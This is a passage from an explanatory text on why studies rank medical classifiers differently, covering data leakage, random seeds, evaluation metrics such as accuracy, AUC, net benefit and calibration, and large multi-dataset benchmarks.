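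Among the 54 analyses that kept every patient, the winner was a random forest with 99.4% accuracy. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with fewer weighted combinations of them. Yang and Zhao then repeated everything with three other random seeds, which changed the split and the folds. With all 24 original features, the winner was Extra Trees (a relative of random forest that picks its cut-offs more randomly) under two of the four seeds and an SVM under the other two. They also repeated the selection on 15 overlapping training sets and got nine different winning combinations of algorithm and preprocessing. None of this involved leakage. On a much larger scale, Roth found that changing only the seed reversed which algorithm looked better about 10% of the time.

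They also introduced leakage on purpose by filling in missing values, rescaling, selecting features and running PCA once on all 280 records, before cross-validation. By their summary, mean accuracy changed by less than 0.006, though single analyses changed by up to 0.014. The top-ranked analyses with and without leakage differed only in how they filled in missing values. Both were random forests with PCA, and their accuracies differ by 0.0012, which is one prediction out of 840 (280 patients, three times each).

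The rank correlation between the leaky and the clean order was 0.952, where 1 means the same order. When Yang and Zhao ran the clean analysis on all 400 records, its correlation with the original order was 0.886. Adding 120 patients and redrawing the folds therefore changed the order more than the leakage did. The records in this file are so easy to classify that a tiny change can alter the order, so not every new winner can be attributed to leakage.

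PCA, a legitimate choice, had a larger effect. It raised XGBoost's accuracy from 97.4% to 98.9%, improved decision trees and k-NN, and lowered the accuracy of logistic regression. Two careful teams could disagree about XGBoost and logistic regression only because one used PCA and the other didn't.

### Predictors that follow from the diagnosis

Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from creatinine in the blood and albumin in the urine, and both are features in the kidney file. A classifier that uses them may only be recovering the diagnostic rule, and Yang and Zhao's precautions can't prevent this.

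Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar scored 19 studies for such features in their July 2026 review, *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*. The 14 studies with high leakage scores had a mean accuracy of 95.5%, against 80.2% for the other five. This difference doesn't measure the effect of leakage alone. All eight studies that used the UCI file are in the high-leakage group, so the comparison is partly between an easy file and harder ones.

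Removing features from a single file is a fairer test. When Yang and Zhao removed the kidney-function, urine and blood-count features, the accuracy of Extra Trees fell from 99.1% to 89.2%. Removing creatinine and urea alone lowered it by only 0.1 points, since the other tests carry much of the same information. They tried this only with Extra Trees, so the results don't show whether the ranking of classifiers would change.

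It is also debatable whether these features count as leakage. The information is available for a new patient, who can have a creatinine test. But a doctor who has the result can apply the definition of the disease without a classifier. Calling the features leakage therefore seems right for a paper that claims to detect kidney disease early.

Hossain and colleagues also added such features to four models in steps. "Proxy" features are closely related to the diagnostic tests, and "direct" features are part of the definition:

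| Model | Neither | Proxy features | Direct features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (a version of boosting) | 97.50% | 97.50% | 98.75% |
| CatBoost | 96.25% | 97.50% | 100% |
| Stacked ensemble (several models combined) | 96.25% | 97.50% | 100% |
| AdaBoost | 92.50% | 97.50% | 100% |

LightGBM is first without the leak, tied with the others in the middle column, and last with direct features. All the accuracies are multiples of 1.25 points, which is consistent with a test set of 80 patients. If so, LightGBM is last by only one patient. AdaBoost's change is more interesting because it made up a deficit of four patients. When a feature nearly determines the label, a weaker algorithm can match stronger ones.

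The largest test of this kind is by Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 people in a US telephone survey had ever had a heart attack. They started with 39 features, then removed two that often follow a heart attack: a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest CT scan. A stricter version kept only 15 features that people can report without a clinician's input.

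| Model | AUC, 39 features | AUC, 37 features | AUC, 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| LightGBM | 0.8925 | 0.8428 | 0.8211 |
| Logistic regression with curves | 0.8912 | 0.8407 | 0.8208 |
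| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 | 0.8178 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |

(TabICL and TabPFN are neural networks that arrive already trained to classify tables in general. The explainable boosting machine adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus some pairs.)

Removing the two features lowered every model's score by 0.049 to 0.051 and hardly changed the order. First place moved from a tie between CatBoost and TabICL to TabICL alone and then to the explainable boosting machine, but by a margin of 0.0001 each time.

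Removing the leaking features widened the spread between the ten models from 0.0028 to 0.0045, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe the change as a collapse. The leak had made all ten models look better by about the same amount, so it neither created a false winner nor hid a real one.

Some of that 0.05 may not be leakage, because people can be diagnosed with coronary heart disease before a heart attack, and an "ever diagnosed" answer doesn't record which came first. This hardly matters for comparing algorithms, since every model lost the same amount. If two survey studies report AUCs of 0.89 and 0.84, the difference may well come from the survey questions they used rather than from their algorithms.

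### When leakage changes the order

Suppose algorithm A is truly ahead of B. With leakage, the measured lead is

$$\text{true lead} + (\text{A's gain from the leak} - \text{B's gain from the leak})$$

The leak changes the order only if it raises B's score more than A's and the difference exceeds A's true lead. A large leak can therefore leave the order unchanged if it raises both scores by similar amounts.

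Sharma measured these gains directly. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran three algorithms on eight datasets, with and without each leak, on the same splits. The figures are average gains in AUC, in percentage points:

| Leak | Logistic regression | k-NN | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of 20% of test patients added to training | 0.65 | about 1.4 | 2.55 |
| Features selected using all patients | about 2.5 | about 2.5 | 0.74 |
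| Categories replaced by their disease rate in all patients | 2.1 to 2.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |

The k-NN figure for copies follows from the overall average of 1.52. Copies give random forest a 1.9-point advantage over logistic regression, which is larger than many published leads.

Leaked feature selection instead favours logistic regression, the less flexible algorithm, by nearly as much. Sharma suggests that a forest can already ignore many useless features, so it gains less when they are removed using knowledge of the test patients. These gains come from datasets that Sharma deliberately made hard by adding at least 150 columns of pure noise to each. On WDBC, the same leak made almost no difference.

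The third leak raises the scores of all three algorithms about equally, as the heart attack survey would suggest. When a single column carries the leaked information, even logistic regression can use it by giving that column a large weight. Duplicate patient records mainly help the algorithms that can memorise patients, as in the heart files.

Rescaling or filling in missing values before the split had almost no average effect on the AUC (−0.01 and −0.11 points, respectively). Roth found the same for rescaling across 2,047 datasets. Doing either before the split is still a mistake, and the civil war papers show that careless handling of missing values can matter a great deal. But rescaling too early probably did not determine which classifier a paper ranked first.

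When 10% of the records were copied, Roth found the smallest effect for naive Bayes, followed by logistic regression, XGBoost, random forest, k-NN and a single decision tree. This order ranks the gains relative to their spread across datasets, which may partly explain why k-NN shows a larger effect than random forest here but a smaller one in Sharma's results. Sharma's k-NN also used a vote of five neighbours, so the other four could outvote a single copy. As the share of copies rose from 5% to 30%, the decision tree's advantage over logistic regression grew from 0.011 to 0.064 in AUC. The 1,025-row heart file has an even larger share of copies, so a change in the order of classifiers there is unsurprising.

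Researchers can also leak information by rerunning an algorithm and keeping the best test score. Roth did this with several random seeds. With ten seeds, random forest gained 0.016 in AUC on average, and with 100 it gained 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing, because it produces the same model every time. A team that reruns all its algorithms equally often and reports each one's best result would therefore still favour random forest.

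## How the choice of metric changes the winner

Two teams can use the same patients and data split, get the same predictions from each classifier, and still rank different classifiers first because they use different metrics. Accuracy treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. Other metrics weight the two errors differently, or score the predicted risks instead of the yes-or-no answers.

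### Two classifiers and six scores

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Classifier A has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.98, so it finds 50 of the ill patients and raises 18 false alarms. Classifier B has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, so it finds 90 of the ill patients but raises 135 false alarms.

Besides accuracy, four common metrics use these counts. TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and $n$ is the number of patients.

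| Metric | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ | Being right when the answer is "disease", even if many of the ill are missed |
| F1 | $\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$ | Precision and sensitivity together; it falls towards the lower of the two |
| Balanced accuracy | $\frac{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}}{2}$ | Doing well in both classes, however rare one of them is |
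| Net benefit | $\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$ | Finding the ill, minus a penalty for false alarms that depends on $t$ |

In the last formula, $t$ is the risk threshold, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would treat. A doctor whose threshold is 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false alarm counts one ninth as much as a found case. At a 50% threshold, a false alarm and a found case count equally.

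| | A | B | "Healthy" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **0.932** | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| Precision | **0.735** | 0.400 | undefined |
| F1 | **0.595** | 0.554 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.740 | **0.875** | 0.500 |
| Net benefit, 50% threshold | **0.032** | −0.045 | 0 |
| Net benefit, 10% threshold | 0.048 | **0.075** | 0 |

B finds nine in ten of the ill, and its accuracy is still lower than that of calling everyone healthy.

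The six rows are not all independent. Accuracy always equals the net benefit at a 50% threshold plus the share of healthy patients (0.900 here), so those two rows must have the same winner. Balanced accuracy ranks classifiers in the same order as net benefit does when the threshold equals the share of ill patients (10% here). Someone who reports balanced accuracy has therefore chosen how much weight to give false alarms, probably without noticing.

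B finds 40 more ill patients than A but also raises 117 more false alarms. B is better if missing an ill patient is more than about 2.9 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a risk threshold below 25%.

The winner also depends on how common the disease is. If half of the 1,000 patients were ill and both classifiers kept the same sensitivity and specificity, B would win on accuracy (0.875 against 0.740) and on F1 (0.878 against 0.658). Two hospitals could therefore rank the same two classifiers differently just because the disease is more common among one hospital's patients.

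### When ROC curves cross

A and B could be the same algorithm, with a high cut-off for "disease" in A and a low one in B. So when a paper compares the accuracy of several algorithms at the default cut-off of 0.5, the results depend partly on where that cut-off falls among each algorithm's scores.

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against false-positive rate at every cut-off, so the area under it, the AUC, doesn't depend on choosing one cut-off. If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, it is the better choice however harmful each type of error is and however common the disease is. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on those conditions, and a single number such as the AUC can't show when each algorithm is better.

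Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives an example with 100 cases, half of them positive. One model ranks 20 of the positives at the top of its list and orders the other 80 cases at random. A second model ranks 20 of the negatives at the bottom and orders the rest at random. Both have an AUC of 0.70. But if a clinic can follow up only the 20 highest-ranked cases, the first model finds 20 positives and the second finds an average of 12.5. If the clinic can follow up 80, the first finds an average of 42.5 and the second finds all 50.

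They also show how to choose between points on the curves. The best point is the one that a straight line touches first when it moves down from the top left corner of the plot with the slope

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}\times\text{share healthy}}{\text{cost of a missed case}\times\text{share ill}}$$

On a ROC plot, which shows the share of ill patients detected against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, points with the same expected harm lie on a straight line. If 10% of patients are ill and a missed case is as bad as a false alarm, that line has a slope of 9. If a missed case is nine times as bad, the slope is 1. The line from classifier A to classifier B has a slope of 3.1, so A is best in the first situation and B in the second.

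To find out whether crossing curves are common, Provost and Fawcett turned to a 1997 study by Andrew Bradley, who had plotted ROC curves for six algorithms (two neural networks, two decision trees and two statistical methods) on six medical datasets, including the Cleveland heart data. An algorithm dominates if its curve is never below another's. No algorithm dominated on any of Bradley's datasets. In Provost and Fawcett's own study with Ron Kohavi, an algorithm dominated on only one of ten datasets from the UCI repository.

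This is good evidence against naming a "best" algorithm for a medical dataset without saying how much each kind of error matters. It's weaker evidence that the algorithms have different strengths, because on a few hundred patients the curves of six equally good algorithms would also cross by chance. Provost and Fawcett assume that the curves are accurate, and they describe the choice of suitable error bands as an open question.

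Their remedy is to keep every classifier that would be best under some combination of costs and disease frequency, discard the others, and pick one when the conditions are known. For the 1,000 patients above, that would mean keeping both A and B.

### Scoring the predicted risks

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every patient's predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, but a doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more would treat fewer people. Two other metrics take into account the size of the predicted risks.

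The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted risk $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for ill and 0 for healthy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, so lower is better. A patient with a predicted risk of 90% contributes 0.01 to the average if ill and 0.81 if healthy. The score rewards both ranking patients correctly and predicting risks of the right size, but it also depends on how common the disease is. When 10% of patients are ill, predicting 10% for everyone scores 0.09. That looks excellent beside the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone when half are ill, though neither set of predictions distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones.

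Calibration concerns only whether the predicted risks are the right size. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should turn out to be ill. To calculate the calibration error, researchers group patients by predicted risk, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency of illness in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.25 means that predictions are off by 25 percentage points on average. A low error isn't enough to make a model useful, because predicting 10% for everyone in the example would be perfectly calibrated.

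The heart-attack survey study shows how far a ranking by calibration can differ from one by AUC. After Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the two leaking features, their ten models had nearly equal AUCs. The calibration errors were not close at all:

| Models | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Eight conventional models, trained with class weights | 0.234 to 0.291 |
| Two foundation models (TabICL and TabPFN), no weights | 0.010 |
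| Explainable boosting machine, refitted without weights | 0.0031 |
| CatBoost, refitted without weights | 0.0019 |

Classifiers for rare outcomes are often trained with class weights. Only 5.7% of the respondents had had a heart attack, so balanced weights count each respondent who had one about 17 times as heavily as each who hadn't. The model therefore learns as if half the respondents had had a heart attack. It predicts a risk of about 50% for someone whose true risk is 5.7%, and about 81% for someone whose true risk is 20%. The weights hardly change the order in which the model ranks respondents, so these inflated predictions barely affect the AUC.

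Ranking the first ten models by calibration would put the two foundation models far ahead, but because of a weighting setting rather than their design. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues refitted two conventional models without weights, both had smaller calibration errors than either foundation model. Recalibration, which adjusts predicted risks to match observed frequencies in separate validation data, also brought the calibration errors of all ten models to 0.005 or less.

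Class weighting can also distort other rankings. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, a weighted model flags everyone whose true risk is above about 6%, so it would probably have much lower accuracy than the same model without weights. A doctor who used a 10% threshold on the weighted predictions would treat people with a true risk as low as 0.7%.

### Can better predictions score worse?

Improving a model's predicted risks can lower its accuracy. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues demonstrated this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. There were 23% more cancers than the model predicted, so they recalibrated it and scored both versions. The table uses a 10% risk threshold, which doctors often use to choose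 between more and less extensive surgery.

| | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | **0.118** |
| Accuracy | **0.794** | 0.691 |
| F1 | **0.818** | 0.756 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | **0.444** |

The recalibrated version gives higher risks, so more women exceed 10%. Based on the published rates, it finds about 13 more cancers and raises about 105 more false alarms, or about eight false alarms for each extra cancer. A 10% threshold allows nine, so net benefit rises very slightly. Measured by accuracy, the same change is a loss of 92 correct answers. The researchers fitted the correction on the same 894 women, so the better Brier score is unsurprising. The large fall in accuracy is more informative, because ranking the two versions by accuracy would have put the one with the wrong risks first.

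### The dispute over medical metrics

Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that no set of predictions can be expected to score better than the correct probabilities. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, and F1 is the only one that meets neither. It is improper at most medically relevant thresholds, and it leaves out the healthy patients whom the classifier correctly identifies.

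They recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for each class. They advise against accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1. They are mainly concerned with judging whether one model is fit for use, but they consider the Brier score and similar proper measures convenient for comparing models on the same data.

Net benefit doesn't always produce a single winner either, because doctors disagree about the threshold. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries gave reasonable thresholds from 5% to 40%. Classifiers A and B change places in the ranking at 25%, so two clinicians could read the same results and choose different classifiers because their medical judgments differ.

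Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, start from decision theory and reject more of the usual metrics, including the AUC. In their view, the score should be the average value of the outcomes that a classifier's answers lead to:

$$\sum_{i,j} U_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the share of patients who get answer $i$ and truly belong to class $j$, and $U_{ij}$ is the value of that outcome, for example in months of life.

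A less accurate classifier can be better for patients, as an invented example with two equally common types of tumour shows. Each type needs a different treatment. Patients with the first type live 350 months with the right treatment and 300 with the wrong one. Patients with the second type live 500 months with the right treatment and 0 with the wrong one. One classifier is right for 75% of patients and the other for only 62%, but the less accurate one correctly identifies more tumours of the second type (70% against 64%). Patients live 338.5 months on average when the less accurate classifier guides their treatment, and 331.5 months when the more accurate one does.

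By this standard, a metric is acceptable if it adds up the outcomes with fixed weights. Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity do this, each for a particular set of values, as does net benefit at a fixed threshold. Precision and F1 don't, and Dyrland and colleagues conclude that both will misrank some pairs of classifiers in every problem. They say the same of balanced accuracy because its weights change with the share of ill patients. That objection matters across datasets, but it seems too strong for comparisons on a single dataset, where the weights are fixed and could happen to be right.

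Critics of the AUC object that it averages over all cut-offs, although a clinic will use only one. A classifier with a lower AUC can perform better at that cut-off. Van Calster and colleagues accept that no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful, but they keep the metric because it describes how well a model separates the ill from the healthy. They also reject the common complaint that the AUC misleads when a disease is rare, because the rarity of a disease is a separate question from the harm that errors cause. The two positions are compatible if researchers use the AUC to describe a model but not to choose one for a clinic.

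In *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison*, Labatut and Cherifi (2011) recommend accuracy for choosing a classifier for one dataset from the classes it predicts. They favour it because everyone understands what it means, and they suggest adding weights if some errors matter more than others. Many of the proposed alternatives rank classifiers identically for this task because they are rescaled versions of one another. Others can reverse an order but are hard to interpret. In one three-class example, the first classifier leads on accuracy, 0.79 to 0.78, while the second leads on an index that combines precision and sensitivity, 0.62 to 0.60.

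Dyrland and colleagues give some support for using accuracy when nothing is known about the values of the outcomes. If the uncertainty is the same for both classes, averaging over the possible values leads to accuracy as the metric. In their simulation of random pairs of classifiers and random values, accuracy misranked 8.7% of the pairs, the lowest share among the common metrics they tested. Using roughly correct values, with typical errors of a tenth of the scale, reduced the share to 4%.

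In the simulation, a missed disease and a false alarm were equally likely to be the worse error. In medicine, missing a disease is usually worse, so accuracy probably works less well there. A rough estimate of how much worse is often enough to improve on accuracy. A doctor who knows that a missed case is more than three times as bad as a false alarm can choose B over A without knowing whether it is five or twenty times as bad.

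### How much of the disagreement this explains

The choice of metric can't explain the sharpest disagreements in the heart literature. Marikani and Shyamala rank classifiers by accuracy, and so do Khateeb and Usman. Rui's ranking is nearly the opposite of the one by Ratnasari and colleagues, and both also use accuracy. In the Cleveland data, 46% of patients have the disease, so accuracy and balanced accuracy give almost the same weight to the two kinds of error and will usually produce the same winner.

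The metric matters more when two classifiers make different kinds of errors. In the test by Wolfrath and colleagues on patients from outside Cleveland, logistic regression led the transformer by four points on accuracy, with higher sensitivity but lower specificity. On balanced accuracy, the lead shrinks to half a point (72.5% against 72%). The accuracy lead arose mostly because most patients in that test were ill, which favours the classifier that predicts disease more often.

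The choice of metric should matter most for rare outcomes, such as the heart attacks in the telephone survey. A classifier that called everyone healthy would be right for 94% of those respondents, and one that found most of the heart attacks could easily come last in a ranking by accuracy.

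## What benchmarks over many datasets find

A ranking based on a few hundred patients reflects luck and the peculiarities of one dataset as well as the quality of the algorithms. Since the 2000s, several teams have tried to separate these influences by running the same algorithms on a hundred or more datasets. They found a small group of algorithms that usually do well, but none that is reliably the best.

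### How much a simple model leaves to gain

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that the gains from newer classifiers are small and often disappear in practice. He picked ten datasets at random from a collection of published results. For each, he compared the lowest error rate he could find with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. Like logistic regression, it adds up weighted features, but it calculates the weights by assuming a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in each class. Three of the ten datasets are among the common medical files:

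| Dataset | Lowest published error | Linear discriminant analysis | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart | 14.1% | 14.1% | None |
| WBC | 2.6% | 3.8% | About 8 in 699 |
| Pima diabetes | 19.8% | 22.1% | About 18 in 768 |

On the Pima data, the baseline error is 35%. The simple method cuts it by 12.9 points and the best published method by 15.2, so the simple method achieves 85% of the possible gain, the lowest share among the ten datasets. The true shares may be higher, because the lowest of many published error rates is probably due partly to luck, and perhaps to leakage.

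Hand's explanation starts from the overlap between features. If every feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 0.5 with every other feature, the first feature in a linear prediction explains 25% of the variation in the outcome, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4. Hand argues that returns diminish in the same way as models become more complicated, because a simple model already achieves the large gains.

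A related phenomenon is the flat maximum effect, in which very different weights give nearly the same scores because the features are positively correlated and high values of each indicate the same diagnosis. Take ten features on a common scale, with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair. If five of the weights are doubled, the new scores have a correlation of 0.999 with the scores from equal weights. Putting all the weight on a single feature still gives a correlation of 0.91. Two algorithms can therefore learn different weights and still put patients in almost the same order. The cell ratings in WBC are fairly close to this case, since malignant cells tend to score high on most of them. The effect is weaker when each feature carries separate information.

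Willi Sauerbrei objected that a small difference in accuracy can mean a large relative difference in errors. On WBC, linear discriminant analysis makes about 27 errors and the best method about 18, so the simple method makes nearly 50% more. On a dataset of image segments, its error rate is almost six times the best method's (8.3% against 1.4%). Hand accepted the arithmetic but replied that such differences affect few new cases and may vanish when conditions change.

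His evidence for that comes from a British bank. He trained a decision tree and linear discriminant analysis on 2,500 early loan customers and tested both on later ones. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank could not have started using the models until about then. One bank's customers are weak evidence about patients, and Sauerbrei's objection seems right where each extra error is a missed tumour. But a gap of eight or nine patients on WBC may not be statistically significant, as the earlier comparison of the SVM and naive Bayes showed.

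### 179 classifiers on 121 datasets

The best-known benchmark is *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* by Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014). They ran 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets, nearly all from the UCI repository. The datasets include five of the six common medical files (the kidney file came later). The Cleveland task is harder than usual because they kept all five grades of disease. They also counted Statlog as a separate dataset, although it overlaps with Cleveland.

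Fernández-Delgado and colleagues compared 179 classifiers on 121 datasets. A random forest had the best average rank, 32.9, followed by a nearly identical random forest and then an SVM, with 36.8. The researchers called random forest "clearly the best family of classifiers", but the top-ranked forest had the highest accuracy on only 12 datasets, and no classifier came first on more than 16. The top-ranked forest did better than the SVM on 56 datasets and worse on 55.

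On an average dataset, the random forest reached 94.1% of the highest accuracy achieved by any of the 179 classifiers. This makes it a safe choice, and the 94.1% may be too low, because the highest of so many measured accuracies is partly due to luck.

Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, found several faults in the benchmark. For most datasets, the team had tuned the settings on half of the records and reused those records in the final test. This favours algorithms with many settings to tune, so it probably doesn't explain random forest's lead. The team also left a dataset out of a program's average accuracy if the program crashed on it, so different programs had averages over different datasets.

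Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the averages for the top eight programs, using only the datasets on which all eight had run. An extreme learning machine, a neural network that sets its first layer of weights at random, moved into first place with an average of 81.84%. The best random forest had 81.78% and the best SVM 81.30%. The three leading forests were the same program with different settings, so they don't count as three separate successes. On the 119 datasets where both ran, the top-ranked forest beat the SVM by an average of 0.007 percentage points.

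### What an average rank can tell

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends rank-based tests for this kind of benchmark, because a two-point gap may be large on an easy dataset and trivial on a hard one. For two algorithms, it recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the datasets by the size of the gap and checks whether the large gaps mostly favour the same algorithm.

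For more than two, the researcher ranks the $k$ algorithms on each of $N$ datasets, with 1 for the best, and averages the ranks. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks $R_j$ are further apart than chance would make them:

$$\chi^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left(\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right)$$

If all the algorithms had exactly the same average rank, this would be zero. If it is large enough to be significant, a second test compares the pairs. In the usual one, the Nemenyi test, two algorithms differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

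$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

For six algorithms and a 5% threshold, $q$ is 2.85. The average ranks of two algorithms must then differ by at least 2.4 places to be significantly different with 10 datasets, and by at least 0.75 with 100 datasets. García and Herrera (2008) later proposed more powerful ways to compare all pairs of algorithms.

Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, applied these tests to most of the 2014 datasets. He used one program per algorithm, kept the final test records out of the tuning, and added gradient boosting, which the earlier benchmark had lacked. Seven of his 14 algorithms are shown here, with ties for first place counting for every algorithm involved:

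| Algorithm | Average rank | Datasets on which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.04 | 36 |
| SVM with a curved (Gaussian) boundary | 3.36 | 24 |
| Gradient boosting | 3.41 | 25 |
| Neural network | 4.88 | 13 |
| k-NN | 5.32 | 11 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 6.16 | 15 |
| Naive Bayes | 8.23 | 7 |

The first three are significantly better than the rest but don't differ significantly from one another. Even so, random forest came first on only 36 of the 115 datasets, while naive Bayes, second from last on average rank, came first on seven.

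An algorithm can get the best average rank by being consistently good, without ever coming first. Suppose algorithm A comes second on every dataset, while B, C and D take turns in first, third and fourth place. A has an average rank of 2 and the others 2.67. With enough datasets, A's lead becomes highly significant. Adding datasets makes the average ranks more certain, but it doesn't make the winner on the next dataset any easier to predict.

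Wainer also asked when a difference is too small to matter. He trained each algorithm on one half of a dataset, tested it on the other half, and swapped the halves. For the three best algorithms on each dataset, the error rate typically differed by 1.12 percentage points between the two halves, so he treated smaller differences between algorithms as irrelevant. By this standard, the probability of being equivalent was 83% for random forest and the SVM, and 74% for random forest and gradient boosting.

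The threshold is a median over datasets of very different sizes, and a small medical dataset needs a higher threshold. By the coin-toss formula, the accuracy of an 84% accurate classifier would typically differ by about 2.8 points between two halves of the Cleveland data, more than the margin of many published wins on that dataset.

Wainer's average also includes some odd tasks. He turned datasets with several classes into two-class problems by sorting the classes by name and assigning them alternately to the two sides. For the Cleveland data, that would put grades 0, 2 and 4 on one side and 1 and 3 on the other, which has no clinical use.

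### Random forest against logistic regression

*Random forest versus logistic regression* (Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix, 2018) compared the two algorithms on 243 datasets from OpenML, a website where researchers share data and results. The study left random forest at its default settings, as many applied researchers do, and repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times. Random forest was more accurate on 69% of the datasets. On average, its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher and its AUC was 0.041 higher.

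This is a real difference, and somewhat larger than we would expect from Hand's argument. Average accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.4%, so random forest made about a sixth fewer errors. Its lead was only slightly smaller on the 67 datasets from biology and medicine. But the lead varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points, more than twice the average lead. Reliably detecting an average difference of 2 points with that much variation would take about 88 datasets, by the formula that Couronné and colleagues use to plan such studies. The tally by Uddin and colleagues had only eight comparisons between these two algorithms, and logistic regression won five. If random forest really wins 69% of the time, logistic regression would still win at least five of eight comparisons about 7% of the time.

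The number of features mattered more than the number of patients. Random forest did comparatively poorly on datasets with fewer than five features, and its lead over logistic regression grew with the number of features. To check this within one dataset, Couronné and colleagues repeatedly selected random subsets of the seven features in a biomedical dataset of 11,183 records. Logistic regression was ahead with very few features, but random forest overtook it as the number increased. Two heart studies that select different numbers of features could therefore legitimately rank these two algorithms differently.

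The size of the lead also depends on which datasets are included. *Don't dismiss logistic regression* (2020) compared the same two algorithms on 556 OpenML datasets, and random forest led by 0.061 in AUC. On the 277 datasets with 5 to 110 features and 50 to 2,500 records, it led by 0.077. The paper also examines how much of this gap arises because plain logistic regression has no terms for combinations of features. A statistician might well add such terms, so part of the gap may be due to the version of logistic regression tested.

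Couronné and colleagues excluded datasets with missing values, which would rule out the original Cleveland and WBC files. Another widely used collection, OpenML-CC18, accepts only datasets with at least 500 records, so the Cleveland, Ljubljana and kidney files are too small. On many of the datasets that qualify, the algorithms score nearly the same. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenML-CC18 with item response theory, which exam designers use to measure the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. It found that only 15% of the datasets were challenging, and that half of the collection would evaluate classifiers about as well as the whole.

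### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Papers often explain the lack of a single winner with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Under the theorem, all algorithms have the same expected accuracy on cases outside the training data if every possible way of labelling those cases is equally likely.

With three new patients, there are eight possible sets of diagnoses. Any prediction for one patient is correct in four of the eight, so a classifier gets an average of 1.5 patients right. If all eight sets are equally likely whatever the training data, a more sophisticated algorithm can't improve on this, because the training patients carry no information about the new ones.

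Under the no-free-lunch theorem, all classifiers perform equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem. But in real diseases, patients with similar measurements tend to have similar diagnoses, which is why classifiers can beat guessing. An algorithm that suits the patterns common in medicine could therefore be better on most medical datasets without contradicting the theorem. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues cite the theorem when they report that no classifier came first on more than 13.2% of datasets, but noise among nearly equal algorithms would produce a similar result.

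The theorem is even less help in explaining why two teams rank different classifiers first on the same 303 patients, because it describes an average over all problems and the teams are working on one. Their disagreement must come from the sample they test on or from something they did differently.

### Do foundation models win consistently?

The older benchmarks don't include foundation models for tables, such as TabPFN and TabICL in the heart-attack survey. TabPFN was trained on millions of artificial tables. It takes the data for the labelled training patients and the new patients together as input and outputs a probability for each new patient, so it doesn't need to be trained or tuned for each dataset.

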